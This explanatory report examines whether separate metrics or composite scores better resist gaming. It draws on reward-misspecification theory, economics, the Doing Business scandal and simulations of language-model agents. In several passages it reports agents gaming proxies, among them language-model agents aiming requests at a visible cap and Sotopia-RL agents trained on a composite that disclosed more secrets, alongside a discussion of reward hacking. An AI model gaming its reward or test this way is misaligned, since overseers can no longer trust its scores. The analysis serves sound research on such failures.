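Geometry can explain why training an agent on a proxy may eventually lower the true reward. Each way of behaving is a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All the possible points form a shape with flat sides, and training moves the agent in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the true reward increases in a fairly similar direction, both rise at first. When the agent reaches the edge of the shape, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

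A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a designer cares only about survival but rewards survival plus output. Resources are limited, so that

2 × survival + output ≤ 2

| Stage of training | Survival | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resources run out | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Survival and output rise together until the resources run out. After that, giving up one unit of survival frees enough resources for two units of output, so the reward keeps rising while survival falls to zero. The reward is a composite score and doesn't show this decline on its own, but someone who looked at survival separately would see when to stop optimising.

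Karwowski and colleagues also developed a rule for stopping training early. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and ends training when further changes in behaviour raise the proxy too little to be safe. The rule prevented a drop in the true reward in every experiment, but it stopped training sooner than necessary, which lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee against a drop no longer holds if the limit on the angle is wrong.

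They suggest that an expensive check on the true reward, such as expert judgement, could help to set the limit. This second measure would be kept out of training rather than added to the reward. The experiments used one agent in an unchanging environment. In a society of learning agents, what one agent can achieve depends on what the others have learned, so the rule may not apply.

Other theoretical work suggests limiting optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still use a simpler proxy to improve on the status quo.

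Even a small error in a proxy can matter if it rewards a means to the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a modest reward while it stays at an intermediate stage. Moving on to the real goal brings a large reward but then a very long wait, so the agent stays at the intermediate stage. People who run simulated societies often measure means to a goal, such as communication. Reporting these measures separately is safer than adding them to the reward, as long as nobody selects for them.

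### Attributes that the measures omit

The designer in the survival example measured survival, but a proxy can also omit an attribute altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but a machine's proxy includes only some of them. They proved that if the optimisation settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

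The proof is that if an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This increases the proxy score, so the earlier outcome wasn't final.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The table gives the final outcomes if no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy gives equal weight to the attributes it includes.

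| Attributes in the proxy | Each included attribute | Each omitted attribute | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | None omitted | 20.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Each attribute added to the measure reduces the loss here, but those left out fall to zero in every case. The loss can be far worse if an omitted attribute has no effective lower limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimisation then eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.

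In the simulated society of The AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues found that redistributing all income equally produced perfect equality but very low productivity. A planner scored only on equality would not be penalised for the lost productivity. The planner they trained on equality multiplied by productivity raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no tax.

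That score still leaves out labour, but the agents choose how much to work, which limits how far the planner can push them. The theorem assumes a machine that can trade every attribute for every other.

It also assumes that raising any attribute uses up resources, which isn't true of every society. In Clean-up, a planner that maximised the total number of apples would have to keep the river clean even if the river weren't part of its score. The attributes most at risk are those that take resources to maintain and contribute nothing to the measured dimensions.

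Reporting the measured dimensions separately doesn't protect the omitted ones. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum in any outcome of the model, lowering it slightly frees resources that can raise every measured dimension a little, so the new profile Pareto-dominates the old one. Every outcome on the Pareto front of the measured dimensions therefore has all the omitted attributes at their minimum. An evaluator who always prefers the dominating profile will push those attributes down without ever assigning weights to the dimensions.

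A profile can still help if it covers more than the reward does. Suppose a designer trains agents on output and equality but also reports survival. Training may reduce survival, since the reward doesn't include it, but the designer can see it falling and intervene.

One of two interventions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold every attribute outside the proxy constant, which is stricter than setting a minimum for each. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

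The other method is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person rewards the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. This guarantees an improvement as long as those attributes stand out from the rest, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the person combines the two methods, rewarding only the most and least beneficial attributes at each step while the machine holds the others constant, they can reach the best possible outcome.

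Changing the proxy in this way requires the designer to know the current state of every attribute they care about. A broad profile can supply some of that information, but if an attribute is missing from both the reward and the profile, the designer cannot know to add it.

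## Does reporting separate dimensions make gaming harder?

A broad profile can reveal what training neglects, but many people also claim that a set of separate measures is harder to game than a single one. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend a slate of many metrics partly to reduce gaming, and advise against boiling the slate down to one score. The argument needs four premises:

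- *Coverage*: the measures together capture more of the goal than one measure does.
- *Independence*: a trick that raises one measure does not raise the others.
- *Visibility*: if agents neglect a dimension, the profile shows it.
- *Discretion*: the evaluator responds to the profile in a way that agents cannot reduce to a known formula.

Coverage and independence are reasons to use several measures instead of one, but a composite score can include the same measures. Any advantage of reporting them separately has to come from letting readers see each result and decide how to weigh it.

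### Paying for several tasks

Economists have studied coverage with models in which an employer pays an agent to do several tasks. In the best-known model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the agent divides its effort among the tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. The agent earns a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure, and these rates affect both how hard it works and where its effort goes. If teachers earn more when test scores rise, they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

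Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and the job is worthless without some care. Suppose the contractor is willing to work ten hours without a bonus and divide them as the homeowner asks. Suppose also that the value of the job is the geometric mean of the hours spent on speed and on care. If the homeowner pays a fixed fee and asks for five hours on each, the value is 5. A bonus for speed might persuade the contractor to work twelve hours, but the contractor would spend all twelve on speed and the value would be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is the best arrangement of this kind, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

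If the contractor finds an hour of either task equally tiring, he or she will work on both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. Care earns nothing because nobody can measure it, so speed must earn nothing either. If work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can improve both.

This is a strong argument for coverage, because rewarding an incomplete set of measures can be worse than rewarding nothing. But it applies only partly to simulated societies, because the contractor does useful work without a bonus, while a reinforcement-learning agent with no reward has nothing to learn from. Language-model agents are more like the contractor. In GovSim, for example, they often took fairly equal shares although nobody rewarded equality.

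In 1994, Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie studied performance measures that don't fully reflect an agent's contribution to the employer's goal. An agent paid on such a measure puts effort into tasks of little or no value because they raise the measure. Adding measures can tie pay more closely to the goal, but each new measure may also be open to gaming.

A small example shows both effects. An agent in a simulated town can put effort a into growing food, effort b into helping neighbours, and effort g into making empty offers of help. Each effort reduces the agent's payoff by half its square. Only the first two are useful, so the goal is a + b. Measure 1 is a. Measure 2 counts offers of help, so it is b + g.

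If the agent earns w₁ per unit of measure 1 and w₂ per unit of measure 2, it maximises

w₁a + w₂(b + g) − (a² + b² + g²)/2

It therefore chooses a = w₁, b = w₂ and g = w₂. The net value, which is the useful effort minus the cost of all effort, is

a + b − (a² + b² + g²)/2 = w₁ + w₂ − w₁²/2 − w₂²

The table keeps the weight on measure 1 at 1 and varies the weight on measure 2.

| Weight on measure 2 | a | b | g | Net value |
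|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | −0.25 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Rewarding only measure 1 gives a net value of 0.5, because the agent ignores b. Adding measure 2 at half weight raises the net value to 0.75, the most these two measures can achieve. But it also introduces gaming, because empty offers now earn a reward. At full weight the net value falls back to 0.5, and at higher weights it drops below that.

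So the second measure at half weight increases both gaming and net value. It would seem harmful in an experiment that counted only instances of gaming, and helpful in one that measured only the outcome.

A third measure can remove the gaming. Suppose agents send their empty offers to twice as many neighbours as their real ones, and measure 3 counts the neighbours who receive an offer, so it equals b + 2g. Twice measure 2 minus measure 3 is then b. An agent rewarded for measure 1 plus this combination has no reason to make empty offers, and the net value reaches 1.

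*Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows more generally that combining enough informative measures can remove the distortion. But removing it is optimal only if that combination also makes the evaluation as precise as possible. If measures 2 and 3 have independent errors of the same size, the combination in the example has five times the error variance of measure 2 alone. People who dislike risk want compensation when their pay depends on such a noisy score, and agents that learn from it may need more training.

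All these models compare payment based on one measure with a single payment based on several measures combined. They support measuring more dimensions, but they don't test whether reporting those dimensions separately makes gaming harder. In the example, the fix for gaming is itself a composite score, with a negative weight on one of its parts.

### Tricks that raise several measures at once

In the example, the useless effort raised only measure 2. Now suppose that both measures can be gamed and have equal weights. If each measure requires a separate trick, measure 1 is a + g and measure 2 is b + h. If the same trick raises both, they are a + g and b + g. Half the square of each effort is still subtracted from the payoff.

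| Measures | Best weight on each | Net value at best weight | Net value at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both, each with its own trick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both, with a shared trick | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |

A second measure doubles the best net value when gaming each measure takes a different trick. When one trick raises both measures, each unit of gaming is rewarded twice, so the agent puts twice as much effort into gaming as into either useful task. In that case, the second measure still helps a little if the designer lowers both weights, but a designer who assumes that two measures are safe and leaves both at full weight does much worse than with one measure.

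Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, makes a similar point about schools. Testing more subjects encourages schools to teach them. But it doesn't prevent gaming if students can cheat on all the tests, and it takes up more class time.

The usual advice to report several metrics assumes that they are independent, without much evidence for it. Thomas and Uminsky rely on a 2009 article by Andrew Likierman, who claimed that it is "a lot harder to game several of [the metrics] at once". His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and integrity. This shows that a firm followed the advice, but not whether its lawyers gamed the system less.

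*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) also recommends using several "orthogonal" measures, meaning measures that vary independently, to prevent gaming. Its 1,350 main trials compared five ways of coordinating language-model agents as they repaired a shared meeting schedule, but did not test this recommendation. The agents were guided by a score for how bad each part of the schedule was, and this score was a composite that added up problems such as empty slots and double bookings.

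Measures are more plausibly independent when they come from different sources. Thomas and Uminsky describe waiting-time targets for emergency departments in England in the 2000s. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances, which could improve the official figure without changing how long patients felt they had waited. Part of the gap may come from patients misremembering, but a hospital can't easily alter what its patients remember.

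### What a profile can reveal

Some English hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. This could shorten emergency waits, so even an accurate survey of waiting times would have shown an improvement. A separate count of cancelled operations would have revealed that care for other patients had got worse.

A composite of the two measures could still hide this drawback if the shorter waits outweighed it, so a profile has an advantage here. As Manheim points out, an evaluator can use diverse measures without combining them, and combining them makes it harder to check one against another.

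Manheim gives Simpson's paradox as another reason to report results separately. In this paradox, one side does better within every group but worse on the overall average. Suppose one school scores 60 and 80 with two groups of pupils, and another scores 55 and 75 with the same groups. The first school does better with both. But if the lower-scoring group makes up 80 per cent of the first school's pupils and only 20 per cent of the second's, the first school averages 64 and the second averages 71. A simulated society with several kinds of agent can produce the same reversal.

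In a profile, neglect is easier to see than gaming. The next table shows what a reader of the two original measures, a and b + g, would see.

| Agent paid for | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Useful effort | Useless effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both, with half weight on measure 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

A zero on measure 2 makes it obvious when the agent ignores its neighbours. But if the agent games measure 2 at half weight, the profile is identical to the ideal one. To tell the two societies apart, the reader would need something like measure 3, which would be 1.5 in the gamed society and 1 in the ideal one.

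An evaluator who discovers such a blind spot can add a measure to cover it. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza says combining several proxies is almost always useful, particularly if they measure different aspects of the goal. If agents then undermine another aspect, the evaluator can add a proxy for that too. This cycle is known as the "proxy treadmill", and Braganza warns that it takes time and money away from the work itself, as when hospitals hire more administrators and doctors spend their time on paperwork. Extra measures often take little compute in a simulation, but someone still has to read them and check how agents might game them.

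### When agents know the rule

Suppose an evaluator publishes a profile and rewards the agents by a fixed rule they know, R(x₁, …, xₖ), where x₁ to xₖ are the values on the k dimensions. An agent that wants the highest reward chooses the behaviour that maximises R. It would choose the same behaviour if the evaluator instead published R as a composite score and rewarded the agents on that.

A published profile therefore gives agents the same incentives as a published composite when the evaluator's response to it is fixed and known, whether that response follows a weighted mean, a minimum, a set of floors or a vote across the dimensions. In the worked example, the agent would make the same number of empty offers whether the evaluator reported the two measures separately and rewarded the second at half the rate of the first, or published measure 1 plus half of measure 2 as a single score.

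Designers can game a formula even if it is never written down. Suppose an evaluator of societies A, B and C calculates no composite, but rejects any society that scores below 0.40 on any dimension and picks the one with the highest output among the rest. B wins, because A fails on equality and C fails on survival. If C's designer raises its survival from 0.10 to 0.40 while keeping its output at 0.99, C wins instead, and raising survival further brings no benefit. A published score that equals output when every dimension is at least 0.40, and zero otherwise, would have the same effect.

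Manheim describes a similar case with airlines. After regulations limited crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left some of them working more than before.

When the rule is fixed and known, separate reporting changes only what outsiders can see. Readers of C's profile would notice that survival had stopped exactly at the floor, which they could not tell from its excellent composite score. Separate reporting helps if those readers persuade the evaluator to change the rule, but in that case the rule was not fixed.

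Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, defines a proxy broadly enough to cover these cases. A proxy can be an arbitrarily complex procedure and can include expert judgement, as long as it ends in a ranking. It consists of the attributes that actually decide who wins. By this definition, Clifford Chance's seven criteria are still parts of a single proxy if the firm uses them to decide who gets the largest bonuses. Lawyers who worked out how partners weighed the criteria could aim at that weighting as directly as they had once aimed at billable hours.

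Agents don't always need to be told the scoring rule. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn what brings reward over thousands of episodes, and people who submit systems to a competition can study which ones won in earlier years.

Discretion therefore requires the evaluator to respond to something that agents couldn't have predicted, and to do so in a way that tracks the goal. Leaving the formula unpublished isn't enough. An evaluator who reads the messages in the simulated town and discounts empty offers meets both requirements. One who is merely inconsistent is hard to predict but doesn't track the goal. How well people and models do this is an empirical question.

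### Hiding, delaying or randomising the rule

Manheim discusses several ways to stop agents from aiming at a known formula, though each has drawbacks.

| Strategy | How it hinders gaming | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | A trick has to work on more measures | It adds complexity, and the evaluator must check every measure for gaming |
| Secrecy | Agents can't aim at a measure they don't know about | It reduces transparency and wears off as agents work out what earns rewards |
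| Choosing measures afterwards | The evaluator can ignore measures that agents have gamed | It delays feedback, seems unfair and leaves room for favouritism |
| Randomisation | Agents don't know which measures will count, or by how much | It can seem unfair, and rewards may not match what matters |

People who don't know how an evaluator will judge them may distrust the evaluation because they suspect the evaluator of unfairly choosing measures to suit a favourite, and sometimes they will be right. As a compromise, Manheim suggests that the evaluator announce all the possible measures in advance and later be allowed only to drop some of them or change their weights. An uninvolved third party can decide which changes to make. The possibility that a gamed measure will be dropped also gives people a reason not to game it.

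Randomisation does less against simulated agents than one might expect. If the evaluator picks one of three dimensions with equal probability and rewards the agent on that dimension alone, the agent's expected reward is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

If an evaluator scores each run on one dimension, picked at random with equal probability, the expected score is the equal-weight arithmetic mean of the dimensions. An agent that maximises expected reward, as reinforcement-learning agents usually do, therefore behaves just as it would if scored on that mean, provided it doesn't know in advance which dimension will be picked. Randomisation can still discourage gaming by agents that dislike risk or don't know the probabilities. It can also save effort, which lets the evaluator check the chosen dimension more thoroughly.

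A designer can fairly easily keep a hidden measure out of training, because simulated agents are unlikely to complain that it is unfair. But selecting societies by their results on that measure would still make it a target. Fairness also matters to researchers whose systems are ranked, because they can't check a result if the scoring rule is secret.

An evaluator can hide the weights of a composite score, randomise them or choose them after the run without reporting the dimensions separately. A profile leaves readers more room for judgement because it doesn't commit them to a formula, but this also lets anyone who wants a particular result interpret the profile to support it.

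### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. It combined many indicators, on topics such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, into one overall rank. It also published results for each topic.

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and Chinese officials repeatedly complained that this did not reflect the country's reforms. In October 2017, the final draft of the 2018 edition put China in 85th place. China's results had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. At the time, the Bank was trying to raise more capital from its member countries, and China was expected to play an important part.

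According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by a law firm that the Bank hired, staff then simulated adding Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but a senior leader ruled it out for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average, but doing the same for other countries would have raised those countries too.

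A small group of the report's managers then looked for data points they could reasonably question and could change with the least damage to other data. They changed three, one each under starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, which lifted it seven places, back to 78th.

Machen and colleagues concluded that the pressure came from aides to the Bank's president, its then chief executive Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. They found no proof that the president had directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva said she disagreed with the findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021).

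The 2020 edition also contained altered data. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan on the list of most improved countries. They withheld credit for reforms in Azerbaijan, which removed it from the list. In December 2020, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for the four affected countries, including the United Arab Emirates. It discontinued the report in 2021.

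Having many indicators didn't protect the headline rank, because the managers could search them for a small change that they could defend. A change of less than one point was enough to restore the old rank. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, says in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events show he was right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

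Publishing the topic results also did little to expose the altered figures, because they looked like ordinary figures. According to the World Bank, the irregularities were reported internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the 2018 edition came out.

This case is limited evidence about gaming because the people who altered the data worked for the evaluator, not for the countries under evaluation, and there was no version of the report without a headline rank to compare it with. The rank influenced which changes they made, since they judged each option by its effect on China's position. But officials who wanted a better result might have put the same pressure on the topic scores if the Bank had published only those. The investigators recommended written procedures, independent audits and tighter control over who sees the rankings before publication. They also suggested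 sharing the underlying data with outside researchers, which would be just as useful for checking a profile.

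## Simulations run with one objective and with several

Researchers can run the same simulation with one objective and then with several. This makes comparison easier than in the *Doing Business* case, which can't show what would have happened if the World Bank had reported the same data without a headline rank. The clearest examples come from climate economics and water planning, where a computer searches for good policies and no agent inside the model has a stake in the score.

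### A climate policy with one objective or four

DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus, is a simple model of the world economy and climate. A policy in DICE sets how much the world cuts its greenhouse-gas emissions in each period. Cutting emissions costs money and warming causes damage, and both reduce what people can consume. Analysts usually look for the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the discounted total of the well-being people get from consumption, averaged over uncertain futures.

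Garner, Reed and Keller (2016), in *Climate risk management requires explicit representation of societal trade-offs*, ran DICE with that objective alone and then with four objectives:

- Maximise expected utility.
- Maximise reliability, the share of possible futures in which warming never exceeds 2 °C.
- Minimise expected climate damages.
- Minimise the expected cost of cutting emissions.

The researchers tested every policy in 100 possible futures, which differed mainly in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The search algorithm, Borg, generates policies, keeps those that no other policy dominates, and varies them to make new ones. It ended with 2,914 policies on the Pareto front. That number depends partly on a setting that makes the algorithm treat policies with nearly equal results as duplicates.

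| Objective | Worst value on the front | Best value on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, as a change in consumption | −4.74% | −1.71% |
| Reliability of staying within 2 °C | 0% | 100% |
| Climate damages, as a share of consumption | 5.32% | 0.45% |
| Cost of cutting emissions, as a share of consumption | 3.42% | 0.03% |

The first row compares each policy with a world without climate damage. Across the whole front, expected utility varies by the equivalent of about 3 per cent of consumption, while reliability varies over its full range.

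The policy with the highest expected utility has a reliability at or near zero. It cuts emissions slowly and looks much like the policy that only minimises the cost of cutting them, because discounting gives little weight to damage in the distant future. Garner and colleagues also identified a compromise policy that was much more reliable and had far lower damages, with what they call a relatively modest loss of expected utility.

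Delay can also remove options. When the researchers limited changes in emission cuts to 20 per cent every five years, the front shrank to 2,251 policies, and the policies that had been best for reliability and for damages were no longer possible.

In this report's terms, the study compares a composite score with a profile. Expected utility is the composite score, since it combines damages and the cost of cutting emissions, both of which reduce consumption. It doesn't include the 2 °C limit, and reliability ended up at the bottom of its range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this result for an attribute that uses resources and is missing from the proxy.

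The study is good evidence that expected utility leaves out something many people care about. It is weaker evidence against composites, because Garner and colleagues didn't test one that gave reliability a weight. The four-objective search was also unlikely to look worse than the single-objective search, because expected utility was one of its four objectives and a successful search would find the single-objective policy along with thousands of others. Someone still has to choose among these policies, and the two compromises in the paper are the researchers' own illustrations.

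A separate objective can also hide differences between policies. A policy that lets warming peak at 2.1 °C in every future has a reliability of zero, and so does one that lets it reach 4 °C, but their scores on the damages objective differ.

### Water for a city in Texas

The Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas has an active water market, and irrigation uses 85 per cent of the water. Kasprzyk (2010) models a city there that can buy permanent rights, options and temporary leases. The model simulates ten years of river flow, demand and lease prices many times. The city wants a reliable supply at low cost without paying for water it doesn't need.

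Kasprzyk, Reed and colleagues (2009) had used the same case to compare four strategies, starting with permanent rights alone and adding options and leases. The last strategy also had to meet a strict reliability requirement, which this report calls a floor.

In *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2015) found that merging several objectives before searching for alternatives could bias planners' decisions, and that keeping the objectives separate reduced the bias.

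Merging objectives into one score can make a search discard the plan a city would prefer. In an invented example, two water plans cost the same. The first leaves the city 1 unit short in a typical dry year and gives it 9 units too many in a wet one. The second leaves it 5 units short and gives it 3 too many. If the planner adds shortage and surplus together, the first plan scores 10 and the second 8, so the search discards the first. A city that fears shortages far more than surpluses would have preferred the first plan but never sees it, even if the planner publishes separate figures for the second.

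The same applies to anyone who tries many sets of rules for a simulated society and keeps only the one with the best composite score. They need the profile of separate scores before they choose a set of rules as well as after.

When a planner adds measures together, the one that varies most tends to decide the result, and the formula may set an exchange rate between them that nobody intended. These effects are enough to explain the bias. Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka attribute it to Arrow's theorem, which is a less simple explanation and doesn't apply to objectives that add up measured quantities.

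More surprisingly, Reed and Hadka found that adding objectives could make searches with Borg, an algorithm they created, more effective and more reliable. More objectives usually mean that fewer plans dominate one another, which should give a search algorithm less guidance. A test by other researchers would be useful, but the finding suggests that keeping objectives separate may take less computing time than people expect, at least with modern algorithms.

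Neither the climate study nor the water studies tested for gaming. A search algorithm may exploit errors in the model to score better on its objectives, but the researchers didn't check whether it exploited fewer errors when the objectives were separate.

### The same runs judged on two measures

An evaluator can also judge the same runs in more than one way. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) includes a simulation in which language-model agents request shares of a common resource under different rules. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 Mini agents instructed to maximise total welfare. Overclaiming measures how far agents' requests exceed their needs.

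| Rule | Efficiency | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| No cap on requests | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Cap that agents can't see | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Cap that agents can see | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap, plus a norm of requesting only what one needs | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

Congestion pricing is best on efficiency, and the visible cap with the norm is best on overclaiming. Of the five options, only those two and the hidden cap are on the Pareto front, so the profile rules out the other two without any weights.

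A composite score could rank the remaining rules, but the ranking would depend on the weight given to each measure. If the score is efficiency minus w times overclaiming, congestion pricing scores highest when w is below about 0.65, the hidden cap when w is between 0.65 and 1.27, and the norm when w is above that. The paper describes these comparisons between rules as post-hoc, so they are better evidence of how the choice of measure affects the ranking than of which rule is best.

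The experiment also contains an example of a known limit becoming a target. The researchers counted requests for exactly the cap in decisions where the agent's true need was below 30. When agents were told to maximise total welfare, the count was 2 out of 256 with the cap hidden and 16 with it visible. For self-interested agents, the counts were 0 and 7. Adding the norm reduced the visible-cap count to 0 in both cases. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier argument that agents who know a threshold may aim for it.

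### SOTOPIA's seven dimensions

Research on how language models behave towards one another often uses *SOTOPIA* (2023), a simulation in which agents with private goals talk over many turns. The tasks include persuasion, negotiation and collaboration. A human or a language model then scores each agent on seven dimensions. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) lists the score ranges below.

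| Dimension | What the evaluator judges | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Whether the agent behaved in keeping with its character | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | Whether the agent learned something new | 0 to 10 |
| Financial and material benefits | What the agent gained, now or later | 0 to 10 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship improved or got worse | −5 to 5 |
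| Secrets | Whether the agent kept private information private | −10 to 0 |
| Social rules | Whether the agent followed norms and laws | −10 to 0 |

The overall score is the mean of the seven dimension scores, so it runs from about −3.6 to 6.4. Every dimension has a ten-point range, and a one-point change on any of them moves the mean equally. An agent that loses all ten points for giving away its most important secret can therefore make up for it by going from total failure to complete success on its goal.

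These scores measure one agent's performance, not a society's outcomes. An agent could score well on its goal by persuading its partner to accept a bad deal.

Researchers sometimes measure all seven dimensions but focus on only one or two of them. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows agents through a long series of conversations, scores all seven but concentrates on believability and goal because the others vary little. The 2026 paper focuses on the goal score and the overall mean.

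### Training on one dimension or three

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used SOTOPIA to compare training on one dimension with training on several. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o.

Each of the agent's utterances then needed its own reward. After each conversation, GPT-4o rated how much each utterance had contributed to the outcome, from 0 to 1. The reward was this rating multiplied by the score for the whole conversation. If the conversation scored 8 for the goal and an utterance was rated 0.5, its reward was 4. A second model learned to predict these rewards from the conversation so far, and its predictions were used to train the agent with reinforcement learning.

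Some agents were trained on a single dimension, and others on the average of their goal, relationship and knowledge scores after these were put on a common scale. The table shows results on all 90 scenarios and on the 14 hardest, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | Goal, hard | Goal, all | Secrets, hard | Secrets, all | Overall mean, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 7.80 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 3.55 |
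| Goal | 7.21 | 8.11 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 3.80 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 8.33 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 3.91 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 7.76 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 3.82 |
| All three, equal weights | 7.81 | 8.57 | −0.26 | −0.61 | 3.94 |
| All three, one weight doubled | 7.05 to 7.41 | 8.12 to 8.45 | −0.17 to −0.71 | −0.74 to −1.31 | 3.60 to 3.90 |
| All three plus believability | 6.30 | 7.11 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 3.41 |

Training on the equal-weight composite produced the highest goal scores. On the hard scenarios, it scored 7.81 on the goal, compared with 7.21 for training on the goal alone. Training on relationships alone also produced slightly higher goal scores than training on the goal alone, so a proxy for one dimension can be a useful training signal for another.

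But the advantage depends heavily on which dimensions are included and how they are weighted. Doubling any one of the three weights removed most or all of it on the hard scenarios. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the goal score below that of the model trained only by imitation. Believability barely varies between the agents, so it may have added more noise than information.

How the researchers divided credit among utterances affected the trained agent's score more than the number of dimensions did. When every utterance received the conversation's goal score, the agent scored 5.61 on the hard scenarios. Judging each utterance's contribution raised that to 7.21, a gain of 1.60, compared with 0.60 from adding two dimensions.

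The results for secrets are the most useful part of the study for judging composites, because every composite of the three dimensions made agents worse at keeping secrets than any single-dimension reward did, on both sets of scenarios. On the full set, the secrets score was −0.06 after training on the goal alone and −0.61 after training on the equal-weight composite. Six complete disclosures in every hundred conversations would produce a score of −0.60. Neither the relationship reward nor the knowledge reward had this effect on its own, so the cause seems to be an interaction between them.

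The overall mean still rose from 3.80 to 3.94, because the lower score on secrets reduced it by only about 0.08. The paper's main results list believability, relationship, knowledge, goal and the mean but omit secrets, so the decline appears only in the full results in the appendix. A profile can show a decline that the mean hides, provided that it includes the dimension that got worse and that someone reads it.

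### Did the composite reduce reward hacking?

Yu and colleagues say that rewards with several dimensions reduce reward hacking. They treat an improvement as reward hacking if it appears only with one conversation partner, appears only with one judge, or doesn't carry over to people, and they tested for all three.

The agent trained on the composite had a higher goal score than the one trained on the goal alone with each of five partner models, by margins from 0.10 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.84 with Qwen2.5-72B. With Claude, however, its overall mean was lower, at 3.24 against 3.43. Across five judges, its lead on the goal score ranged from 0.56 to 0.90.

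These checks make it unlikely that the agent had merely learned the quirks of GPT-4o, but they can't rule out that it had learned something all the judges rate highly. All five judges are language models and may share the same errors, so human ratings are a better test.

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Sotopia-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
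| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Three dimensions combined | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

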